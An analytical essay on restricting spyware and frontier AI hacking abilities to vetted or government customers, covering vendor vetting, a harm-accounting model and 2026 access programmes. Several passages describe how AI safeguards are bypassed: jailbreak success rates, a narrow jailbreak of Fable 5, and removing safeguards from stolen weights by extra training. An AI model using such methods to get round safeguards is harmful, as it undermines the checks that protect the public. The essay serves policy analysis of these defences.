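# Limiting powerful AI to vetted government customers: does it reduce harm?

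## What government-only sale means and how to judge it

Government-only sale means that a company sells a powerful tool only to state agencies. Makers of phone spyware have long worked this way, and they present the restriction as a safeguard that lets police and intelligence services investigate terrorists while keeping criminals from spying on anyone they like. In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models began to limit access in related ways. Whether such limits reduce harm depends on several factors that people tend to treat as one. Excluded users may do the same damage with another tool, approved customers may do damage of their own, and copies may leak. People who would have used the tool for protection also go without it.

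Spyware is software that secretly takes data from a phone or computer and can turn on its microphone or camera. To install it remotely, the operator needs a vulnerability (a weakness in the device's software) and an exploit (code that uses the weakness to break in). A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. One exploit is rarely enough, because a modern phone keeps each app in a sealed compartment. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), a study of the trade by the company's threat analysts, describes exploit chains that often contain three or four zero-days: one to run code on the phone, another to get out of the compartment, and another to take full control. Some chains work only if the target taps a link, while others require no action from the target.

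Surveillance vendors are companies that sell spyware, phone-extraction tools or similar products, mostly to governments. They sell something close to a full service. A leaked offer from Intellexa covered the infection of up to ten phones at a time, a system for sorting the stolen data, maintenance and staff training. The government customer then chooses the target, sends the bait and reads the results. Google was tracking about 40 such vendors in early 2024.

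### Why vendors sell only to states

The clearest reason is legal. Breaking into someone's phone without consent is a crime in most countries, and state agencies are almost the only buyers that can be legally authorized to do it.

Export rules push in the same direction. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) traces how these rules grew. Forty-two countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement on the export of weapons and sensitive technology, and in 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their common list. The agreement is not legally binding, but members usually copy the list into their own regulations. An exporter then often needs a licence, which is a government's permission to sell a controlled product to a named foreign customer or country. The European Union has its own regulation, last rewritten in 2021.

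Israel matters most here. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) counts at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or phone-extraction tools since 2011, 56 of them from firms based in Israel or connected to it. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, needs one licence before it may discuss a sale and another to complete it. The importing government must also sign a declaration addressed to Israel's defence ministry, and a private buyer has no government to sign one.

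Sellers can also cite government-only sales and export licensing to support their reputation. In a press release, NSO Group (2021) described its products as "for the sole use of vetted-and-approved, state-administered" agencies, and in January 2026 it again cited strict export licensing as a sign of its good conduct. In The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*, Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now, replied that Israel has approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. Her point seems right, though limited. A licence shows that the exporting state agreed to the sale, and states agree to sales for diplomatic as well as humanitarian reasons. Feldstein and Kot counted 74 buyers and classed 44 of them as autocracies.

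Government-only sale is the stated policy of the best-known vendors, but it does not describe every seller. SMEX (2025), a Lebanese digital-rights organisation, writes that vendors "typically" sell only to governments, and Feldstein and Kot also mention private clients, as well as a lower tier of small firms and hackers for hire.

### What "vetted" means

The most detailed vendor account of customer vetting is NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2023). When the sales staff find a prospect, the compliance team scores the country from 1 to 100, using nine published indices on subjects such as press freedom, corruption and the rule of law. It then grades the deal from A to D according to the product, the kind of agency, the length of the licence and the territory in which the customer may use it. The score and grade together determine the deal's risk class. Riskier deals get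 more checks, such as searches of the local-language press, interviews with the agency and reports from outside investigators. A management committee decides on the deal, and a board committee can veto it.

The company will not deal with a country that scores below 25 (the floor was 20 until 2021), and it keeps a list of 58 countries it refuses outright. It says it turned away about 10% of new opportunities on human rights grounds between 2021 and 2023. At the end of that period, it had 56 customers in 31 countries.

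Customers also promise in their contract with NSO Group to use the product only against terrorism and serious crime, as the contract defines them, to obtain any warrants local law requires, and not to target people for their politics, religion or lawful defence of human rights. The company rechecks each customer every year, but it says it cannot see in real time how customers use the product and does not know whom they investigate.

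Vetting consists of the seller's judgement about a country and an agency, made before the sale, and the customer's promises, which the seller cannot monitor. Requiring a minimum country score excludes some of the worst buyers, but it cannot separate a careful police unit from a vindictive one in the same country. Interviews and outside reports might, but outsiders cannot check how well they do. Amnesty International (2021) argued that NSO Group could publish the number of clients it vets and the steps it takes without naming anybody. Disclosure has since become less detailed. According to The Record, the company's January 2026 report gave neither the number of its customers nor the number it had refused or dropped.

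### From spyware to AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike spyware, it is used mostly for harmless purposes. The trouble comes from its dual-use abilities, which are useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. Trade law uses "dual-use" more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military uses. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of who should get AI with strong hacking abilities, gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which a program attacks a network to find its weak points. A hospital can run such a program to learn what to repair, but an extortion gang can run it on the same hospital to learn where to get in.

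Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and use filters and monitoring to block them. These safeguards are imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers got past them about half the time when given ten attempts. A developer that does not want to rely on these safeguards alone can also limit who has access to the model.

How much control a seller keeps depends on where the model runs. With hosted access, the model stays on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud company, and customers send it requests over a network. The operator can inspect the requests and close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters (the "weights"), so nobody can withdraw access afterwards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) add in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that someone who has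 the weights can often remove the safeguards with some extra training. A thief who obtains a hosted model's weights can therefore use it much as if it were open-weight.

The developer of a hosted model can see far more of what its customers do than a spyware vendor such as NSO Group can. NSO's customers operate its system themselves, and the company deliberately designed it to keep itself out of their data. But if a government insists on running the model on its own closed computers, the developer loses that visibility and is in roughly the same position as NSO.

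### The range of access rules

Strict government-only sale is one of several possible arrangements. The loosest is open weights, which anyone can use without paying. Open sale lets anyone who pays have the tool. Sale only to governments and vetted companies is stricter, followed by government-only sale and then no release at all.

*Asymmetry by Design* sets out a similar scale for AI with hacking abilities, running from Promote Access through Manage Access to Deny by Default. At its strictest, Deny by Default shuts out everyone except the developer and governments. The study reserves that approach for very dangerous abilities, such as those that would give a poorly funded hacker the powers of a nation-state.

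Vetted access programmes sit in the middle of the scale. In these, a company checks a customer's identity and purpose before unlocking capabilities that are blocked for others. In one example from the study, the makers of major operating systems get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use it to show that a flaw is exploitable, but cannot get a detailed plan of attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the model with its safeguards on. In another scheme, only the operator uses the model, attacking other organisations' systems at their request and telling them what it found. This protects many organisations while giving very few people access to the model. A government-only rule could include a similar service, which would reduce the damage the rule does to everyone else's defences.

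Separately from this scale, access rules differ in whether they depend on the customer's category or use of the product. Customer-category control grants access to certain kinds of customer, such as government agencies, regardless of what they do with the product. Use-based control makes access depend on what the customer does with it, and the seller enforces this through contract terms, monitoring and cut-off. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish a "user policy", which covers identity and trustworthiness, from a "use case policy", under which a customer states an intended use and the developer checks later requests against it.

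Pure government-only sale is customer-category control that tests only whether the buyer is a government body. An interior ministry that wants to read a journalist's messages passes, while a hospital that wants to test its own network fails. That result looks perverse, and the test is defensible mainly because legitimate use is hard to observe. A seller can establish fairly easily whether a buyer is a police force, but finding out whether the buyer's purposes are honest takes continuing work, and customers adapt to being watched. Shah and colleagues recall that when American banks had to report large cash movements, some customers split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 threshold, until lawmakers made the splitting a crime.

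Most real arrangements mix the two controls. NSO Group's contracts include detailed use-based limits, but the company cannot see how customers use the software. It can enforce those limits only after someone outside complains, so the category test is the main control in daily operation. That test is a weak safeguard. Roberts and colleagues warn against judging how responsibly a state will use spyware by whether it bought the software commercially. States also abuse tools that they build themselves.

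### Counting the harm

A simple sum keeps the considerations apart:

**Total harm under a rule = harm by excluded users + harm by approved customers + harm through leakage + harm from defences lost.**

Excluded users are the people the rule keeps out. Some of them will find another tool, and the substitution share, *s*, is the share of their harm that still happens as a result. The rule prevents all of their harm if *s* is 0 and none of it if *s* is 1. Approved customers are those the rule lets in, and their term covers what they do with the tool against journalists, opponents or anybody else. Leakage occurs when a restricted tool, or a working copy of it, reaches people who were never approved. Someone who obtains a leaked copy counts under leakage and should not be counted again under substitution.

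The last term is the easiest to forget. If security teams cannot use a tool that finds flaws, some flaws go unfixed. *Asymmetry by Design* calls the result an "offensive overhang". Defenders lack the newest capabilities while a few states or leading projects race ahead, so they are unprepared if one of those states or projects attacks or has its model stolen.

The numbers in this example are invented and only show how the sum works. Under open sale, outsiders do 100 units of harm and states do 40, for a total of 140. Under government-only sale, outsiders do 100*s*, where *s* is the share of their harm that remains. States still do 40, leakage adds 10 and lost defences add 20, so the total is 100*s* + 70. This is less than 140 only if *s* is below 0.7. In this example, the rule therefore reduces total harm if it prevents more than 30% of the harm outsiders would have done, and increases it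 if it prevents less.

Suppose next that the seller can monitor its government customers and that this halves the harm they do, from 40 to 20. The total falls to 100*s* + 50, and the threshold rises to 0.9. Good monitoring would rescue the rule even where most excluded users find substitutes. (The halving has to be a net figure. A ministry that loses its account may buy from someone else, and whatever it does with the replacement still counts.)

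Government-only sale can also be compared with no release. Here we assume that leakage is zero and that states replace the missing tool at the same rate as outsiders, so states do 40 × *s* of harm. Lost defences should be larger than under government-only sale, because police and government security teams also go without the tool, and we set them at 40.

| Arrangement (all numbers invented) | Outsiders | States | Leakage | Lost defences | Total if *s* = 0.5 | Total if *s* = 0.8 |
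|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Governments only | 100*s* | 40 | 10 | 20 | 120 | 150 |
| Governments only, monitored | 100*s* | 20 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 130 |
| No release | 100*s* | 40*s* | 0 | 40 | 110 | 152 |

When *s* is 0.5, government-only sale is better than open sale but worse than both monitored sale and no release. A defender of the rule who compares it with open sale and a critic who compares it with no release can both be correct. Another option is to sell to everyone and monitor every customer. At *s* = 0.5, the government-only rule prevents 20 of 140 units of harm, so monitored open sale would do better if it prevented more than a seventh of the total. When *s* is 0.8, government-only sale is worse than open sale, and no release is slightly worse still.

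The states' 40 units appear on both sides of the comparison between open sale and unmonitored government-only sale, so they cancel. The threshold would still be 0.7 if they were 400. Evidence that governments abuse a tool therefore does not by itself show that selling only to governments is worse than selling to everyone. It is relevant to whether anyone should sell to those governments at all, and to how much monitoring is worth. The states' units no longer cancel if the rule changes what states do. Vetting that turns away the worst governments lowers the states' term. Exclusive possession might raise it, if a state grows bolder when its targets have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

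The sum has two weaknesses. First, its "units" hide a moral judgement. There is no agreed way to weigh a hospital's computers going down against a dissident's sources being exposed through her phone, and much of the dispute over government customers is about how to weigh such harms. Second, the good that states do with these tools is even harder to count. The sum includes it only indirectly, as protection lost when states go without the tools. NSO Group says secrecy keeps most of these successes from public view, which is plausible, but it also means outsiders have to rely largely on the seller and its customers to know how large the benefit is.

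The other weakness is that the substitution share, *s*, changes over time. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, *s* for any particular AI capability may start low and rise steeply within months as freely downloadable models catch up. A restriction could then prevent a good deal of harm in its first months and very little after a year, while the losses to defenders would continue for as long as it stayed in force. Much of its value would depend on what defenders manage to repair in the early period.

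## How access to the strongest AI models is restricted today

In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), began withholding their models' best hacking abilities from ordinary customers. Neither company reserves them for governments. Many approved customers are companies, and a government security team must meet much the same requirements as a bank's. The US government also influences who gets access. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, then let it restore one of them to a small group of customers. Officials and reporters disagree about how much the government decides now.

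### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic built exclusively for US national security agencies. It is the closest thing in AI to the spyware vendors' practice of selling only to governments. Only customers who work in classified environments can use it. The models refuse less often when given classified material, and Anthropic also improved how they handle intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages that security agencies need. Anthropic says the models went through the same safety testing as its others.

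This is customer-category control, but it hardly works as a safeguard in the way NSO Group's rule is supposed to. A model's refusal to discuss secret documents hinders intelligence analysts and almost nobody else, so keeping the more willing version from the public prevents little harm and deprives outsiders of little protection. The harm depends on how the agencies use that version, and the developer may see very little of that use on classified networks.

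### Project Glasswing

Anthropic introduced its other restrictions because it was worried about hacking. On 7 April 2026 it gave selected companies an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. The companies included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and made it invitation-only.

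Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company added about 150 more on 2 June, in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems. Anthropic chose organisations whose software so many others rely on that a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. The White House had reportedly objected to a wider rollout of Mythos, but Anthropic wrote only that the expansion followed weeks of "close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry and the government.

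Glasswing still selects by category, but the category is now organisations that maintain code the world depends on. It includes a large software maker but not a small hospital, regardless of their intentions. This is defensible because, if only 200 organisations can have the tool, giving it to those who write the hospital's software protects more people than giving it to the hospital. Anthropic also treats the list as a stopgap. It expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

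### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI, by contrast, started with a programme that almost any security worker could apply to join. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and in April began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective tests that a computer could largely apply, such as identity checks. Members got fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work.

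Users in the top tiers could also request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model OpenAI trained to refuse less and to analyse finished programs without their source code. OpenAI released it more cautiously, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, a source told Axios (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). OpenAI separately gave the model to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. In May, OpenAI announced a limited preview of a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026).

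The programme now belongs to a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers. As of late November, OpenAI's rules allow individuals, companies and governments to apply for Daybreak Blue, which supports defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and is closed to individual applicants. Even Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest specialised model.

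The tiers unlock less as the models get stronger. Blue access reduces refusals on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models, Blue customers get the same safeguards as the public and only Red access reduces them. OpenAI had signalled this in September, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

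Daybreak is a vetted access programme that also limits what approved customers may do with their access. They may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into products for others. Neither a large contract nor being a government guarantees approval, and customers outside government can also be approved.

### From a voluntary order to a worldwide shutdown

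The US government took its first formal step on 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The law firm WilmerHale describes the terms in its client guide, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. Developers may let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before release. National security agencies run classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The government can also choose "trusted partners" to share the early access, to help prepare critical infrastructure. The order creates no licensing requirement, compulsory testing or government veto, and developers still decide when to release their models.

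Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power and sent Anthropic an export control directive. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class model for the general public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. It had also unveiled Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards, for Glasswing members. The directive barred every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

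The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing the model's safeguards, and said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and a demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company accepted that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, but argued that if one narrow jailbreak were generally enough to withdraw a model, nearly all new releases would stop. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

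Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. At least for the moment, officials were relying more on limiting who could use a model than on its technical safeguards. That makes sense only if they trusted a short list of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers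 more than they trusted Fable's safeguards to withstand use by the whole public.

OpenAI announced a similar limit the same day. At the administration's request, it offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, and it did not name them. OpenAI's assessment was that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. The company objected that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default. AsiaOne also quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who complained that appointees were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

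These limits were temporary. OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol, with standard safeguards, to customers without special approval, and the government let Anthropic restore access to its models after weeks of negotiation.

### Does the White House approve customers?

In mid-July the administration opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. Companies and public bodies report flaws to Gold Eagle, which prioritizes them and passes on instructions for fixing them. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The White House (2026) announcement describes sharing and patching flaws but does not mention approving access to models.

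On 17 July, CNBC reported a much larger government role, citing two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now dictating which companies and agencies could use the latest frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves (reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). According to the summary in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval, and one source expected Gold Eagle to put the White House in charge of approvals. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

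The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An official can truthfully deny approving releases while colleagues approve which customers get a model first. Participation under the June order can also be voluntary but hard to refuse, because every developer had just seen what an export control directive could do to a competitor.

Lutnick's letter and OpenAI's announcement show that the government approved customers in June, but the evidence for a standing rule that covers every partner list is two anonymous sources. In August, Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it was expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". That fits CNBC's story, but would also fit ordinary consultation.

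In August, the White House finalised the framework that was supposed to settle the details, but it had still not released it on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings and spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. The sources could not tell which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify.

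The framework excludes open-weight models, so its review covers only hosted models, even though open-weight models are the ones that cannot be recalled after release. The government may have no practical way to limit who uses a model that anyone can download. But people can get a restricted capability without vetting as soon as an open-weight developer releases a model that matches it.

Secrecy has also produced complaints about fairness. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework's text published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported widespread confusion about the programme and described a place among the trusted partners as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in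 corporate America". Companies that want early access to an AI model cannot look up the criteria they must meet, whereas spyware vendors' customers know that they must be state agencies.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. However, in a more recent article, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the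 models or his sources, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the government formally refused a release or the developer decided to wait.

### One model with different safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). The public gets Fable, which blocks or limits help in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations get Mythos, which has some of those safeguards relaxed. The two should perform alike on work that does not trigger the safeguards. In one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

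The restriction therefore lies in settings that Anthropic applies to each customer. This gives Anthropic much finer control than a spyware vendor has. It can unlock malware analysis for one customer and exploit writing for another, then lock either again. But vetting is only as effective as the safeguards on the public version, because anyone who gets past them gets something close to Mythos without an identity check. This is why a jailbreak of Fable 5 could alarm officials who were content for selected companies to have Mythos 5.

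### Anthropic's three tiers

Customers who want Anthropic's cyber safeguards relaxed apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Until October, the program had one level of access and did not include Mythos. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now provide three tiers, each covering Mythos and the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
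|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorized test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
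| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

To get Defense Access, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration details. Both must describe the security work they do. An organisation must also attest that it protects its accounts, for instance by replacing its API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the tier will no longer allow long-lived keys, and staff will need a login method that resists phishing. These rules are meant to stop access from leaking, since a stranger with a stolen key could use the approved customer's version of the model.

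Red Team Access is for people whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission. Their employer must run background checks and control the devices they work on. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's in-house team must prove that the company runs a serious security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of skill, which can be a professional certificate, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test.

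A government red team must provide the same things as an in-house team, except for proof of a security programme. The requirement to have the system owner's permission matters more than this exemption, because it would exclude a ministry that wanted to break into a journalist's phone. But the application relies on the ministry's word, so Anthropic has to catch a false promise later by monitoring what the customer does.

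For that reason it normally requires everyone in the programme to let it retain data, and for Mythos the default is 30 days. It makes an exception for some organisations already exempt from retention. It also plans to let eligible customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control, with automated checks still running on the data.

Some prohibitions apply in every tier. No customer may use the models for extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data or devices, damage in the physical world, or attacks that knock a service offline. Anthropic also bans any request with "stated malicious intent", though this will catch only people who reveal their intent. Covert surveillance is not among the listed examples, but the company's general usage policy also applies in all three tiers. If Anthropic sees a violation, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

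Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems of national importance and describe the work that Red Team Access would not let them do. The published rules don't specify whether officials can reject an applicant or only advise. This could matter a lot to a foreign electricity company, because the US government might one day want flaws in its systems left unrepaired.

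People outside the tiers can still get some of the benefit. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to use Claude Security, a product in which Mythos scans their code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. They can't ask the model for an exploit through it. Approved security firms can offer similar services. This arrangement resembles the scheme in *Asymmetry by Design* in which only the operator uses the model directly.

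### Limits on cryptographic discoveries

In December 2026 the companies also restricted access to what their models had discovered. They had been more open five months earlier, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. On 30 November Anthropic announced another attack, on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

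On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and cited private disclosures from AI companies. US agencies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The new post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses.

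The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

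Access tiers and monitoring work for a hosted model, where the company can close a customer's account. They would be little use here, because a company cannot take back a mathematical method from someone who has understood it. This case is close to no release at all, except that one government knows at least part of what the companies found. Everyone else has a warning and a recommended fix. That may be enough for most defenders, who need to know which encryption to replace but have little use for the details of the attack.

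How far the government pressed for this is again unclear. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause such work, partly for fear that China might steal it, and that some may not have paused. The joint statement announced no pause, and on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to replace the vulnerable encryption in their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

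## The case for limiting access to vetted customers

People who want to limit access to powerful AI models mostly reason from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States restrict the materials and the know-how for these because they can't count on deterring everyone who might use them. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Some capabilities would let a few people do enormous damage.
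2. Most people who would misuse those capabilities cannot build them for themselves.
3. Developers can identify the customers they approve, watch them and cut them off.
4. A delay before everyone has the capabilities gives defenders time to repair what attackers would exploit.

If the premises hold, developers should sell the most dangerous capabilities only to customers whose identity and purpose they know. Whether those customers should be governments is a separate question.

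### The nonproliferation argument

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the argument at length in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They treat rival powers and "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, as different problems. They argue that threats can deter a rival power because it has a lot to lose, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so others have to limit what they can do.

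Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. With limited expertise, it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They argue that AI could supply the missing expertise by guiding a similar group through designing a pathogen, obtaining the materials and spreading it. They add that some models without biological safeguards already outscore experts on virology tests. Those tests measure knowledge, and the argument also depends on a novice with expert advice being able to do the laboratory work.

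Defenders would have the same models as attackers, so Hendrycks and colleagues argue that access should depend on who gains more. If a technology mainly helps defenders, everyone should have it, but if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe, access should be restricted. They put biology in the restricted group because an engineered disease could spread long before anyone had a vaccine. They also include attacks on power and water systems, whose software can go unrepaired for years or even decades because some systems can't stop running for an update and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

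For hosted models, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "know-your-customer" checks like those banks make. A virologist who studies dangerous pathogens could have the safeguards lifted after proving who she is and why she needs the help, while a new anonymous account could not. A customer who tried to get round the safeguards would lose access until passing the identity check again. None of this works for open-weight models, so Hendrycks and colleagues oppose publishing the weights of any model that could help create weapons of mass destruction.

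They worry less about theft by a major power. They want developers to protect weights from well-funded terrorists and from their own employees, but doubt that developers can keep out the most capable states. Trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They expect rivals to guard dangerous models in their own interest, and note that the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. This argument seems more convincing for biology than for hacking. A state can lock away a model that designs pathogens, but it has strong reasons to use one that breaks into computers, and its victims may learn from the attack.

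Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution". They want governments to use the extra time it provides to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

### How a developer would check its customers

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe what the checks might involve. The developer would review the applicant's stated purpose, much as university panels review risky experiments. It would also ask for government-issued identification, check the applicant's name against lists of known terrorists, search the news for signs of criminal activity and look through the applicant's past requests to its models. If the applicant were a riskier organisation, the developer might also find out who ultimately owns it.

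An AI developer would keep checking customers after approving them. It could treat certain changes as warning signs, as banks do, such as a connection from a country under sanctions, a sudden jump in activity or a new account owner. It might have to forbid VPNs, which hide a user's location. It could also inspect any data a customer wanted to use for further training, because that training might give the model a new dangerous skill.

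The developer then has to keep the dangerous capability away from everyone else. One option is to build a version that lacks it, for instance by leaving the relevant material out of the training data, and to give vetted users the full version through a separate secure connection. Another is to let everyone use the full model but require permission for requests that touch the dangerous capability, so most people would never need vetting. Shah and colleagues argue that a simple jailbreak can get past a model that has only been trained to refuse, but would not get past the permission check. The system would still have to recognise dangerous requests, and they describe access control in AI as an emerging field.

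These methods come from industries that mainly worry about impostors and criminals. They would catch a gang posing as a security company, but they would be much less effective against a real police force with bad intentions, because its identification is genuine, its owner is known and it is not on a terrorist list.

### Favouring defenders

*Asymmetry by Design* argues that developers deciding who may use a hacking capability tend to focus on how people could misuse it and neglect to ask which defenders could use it safely. The paper proposes "differential access", which means arranging access so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer would rate its model's hacking skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state), and the highest rating in any area would determine how cautious to be. The developer would then consider how securely each group of defenders could use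 the model and how many other people depend on that group.

In the study's example of Promote Access, one of its three approaches, a developer gives early access to companies that make security products for the energy industry. Many power companies have too few AI specialists to do much with the model themselves, so governments would also help them test and adopt the finished products.

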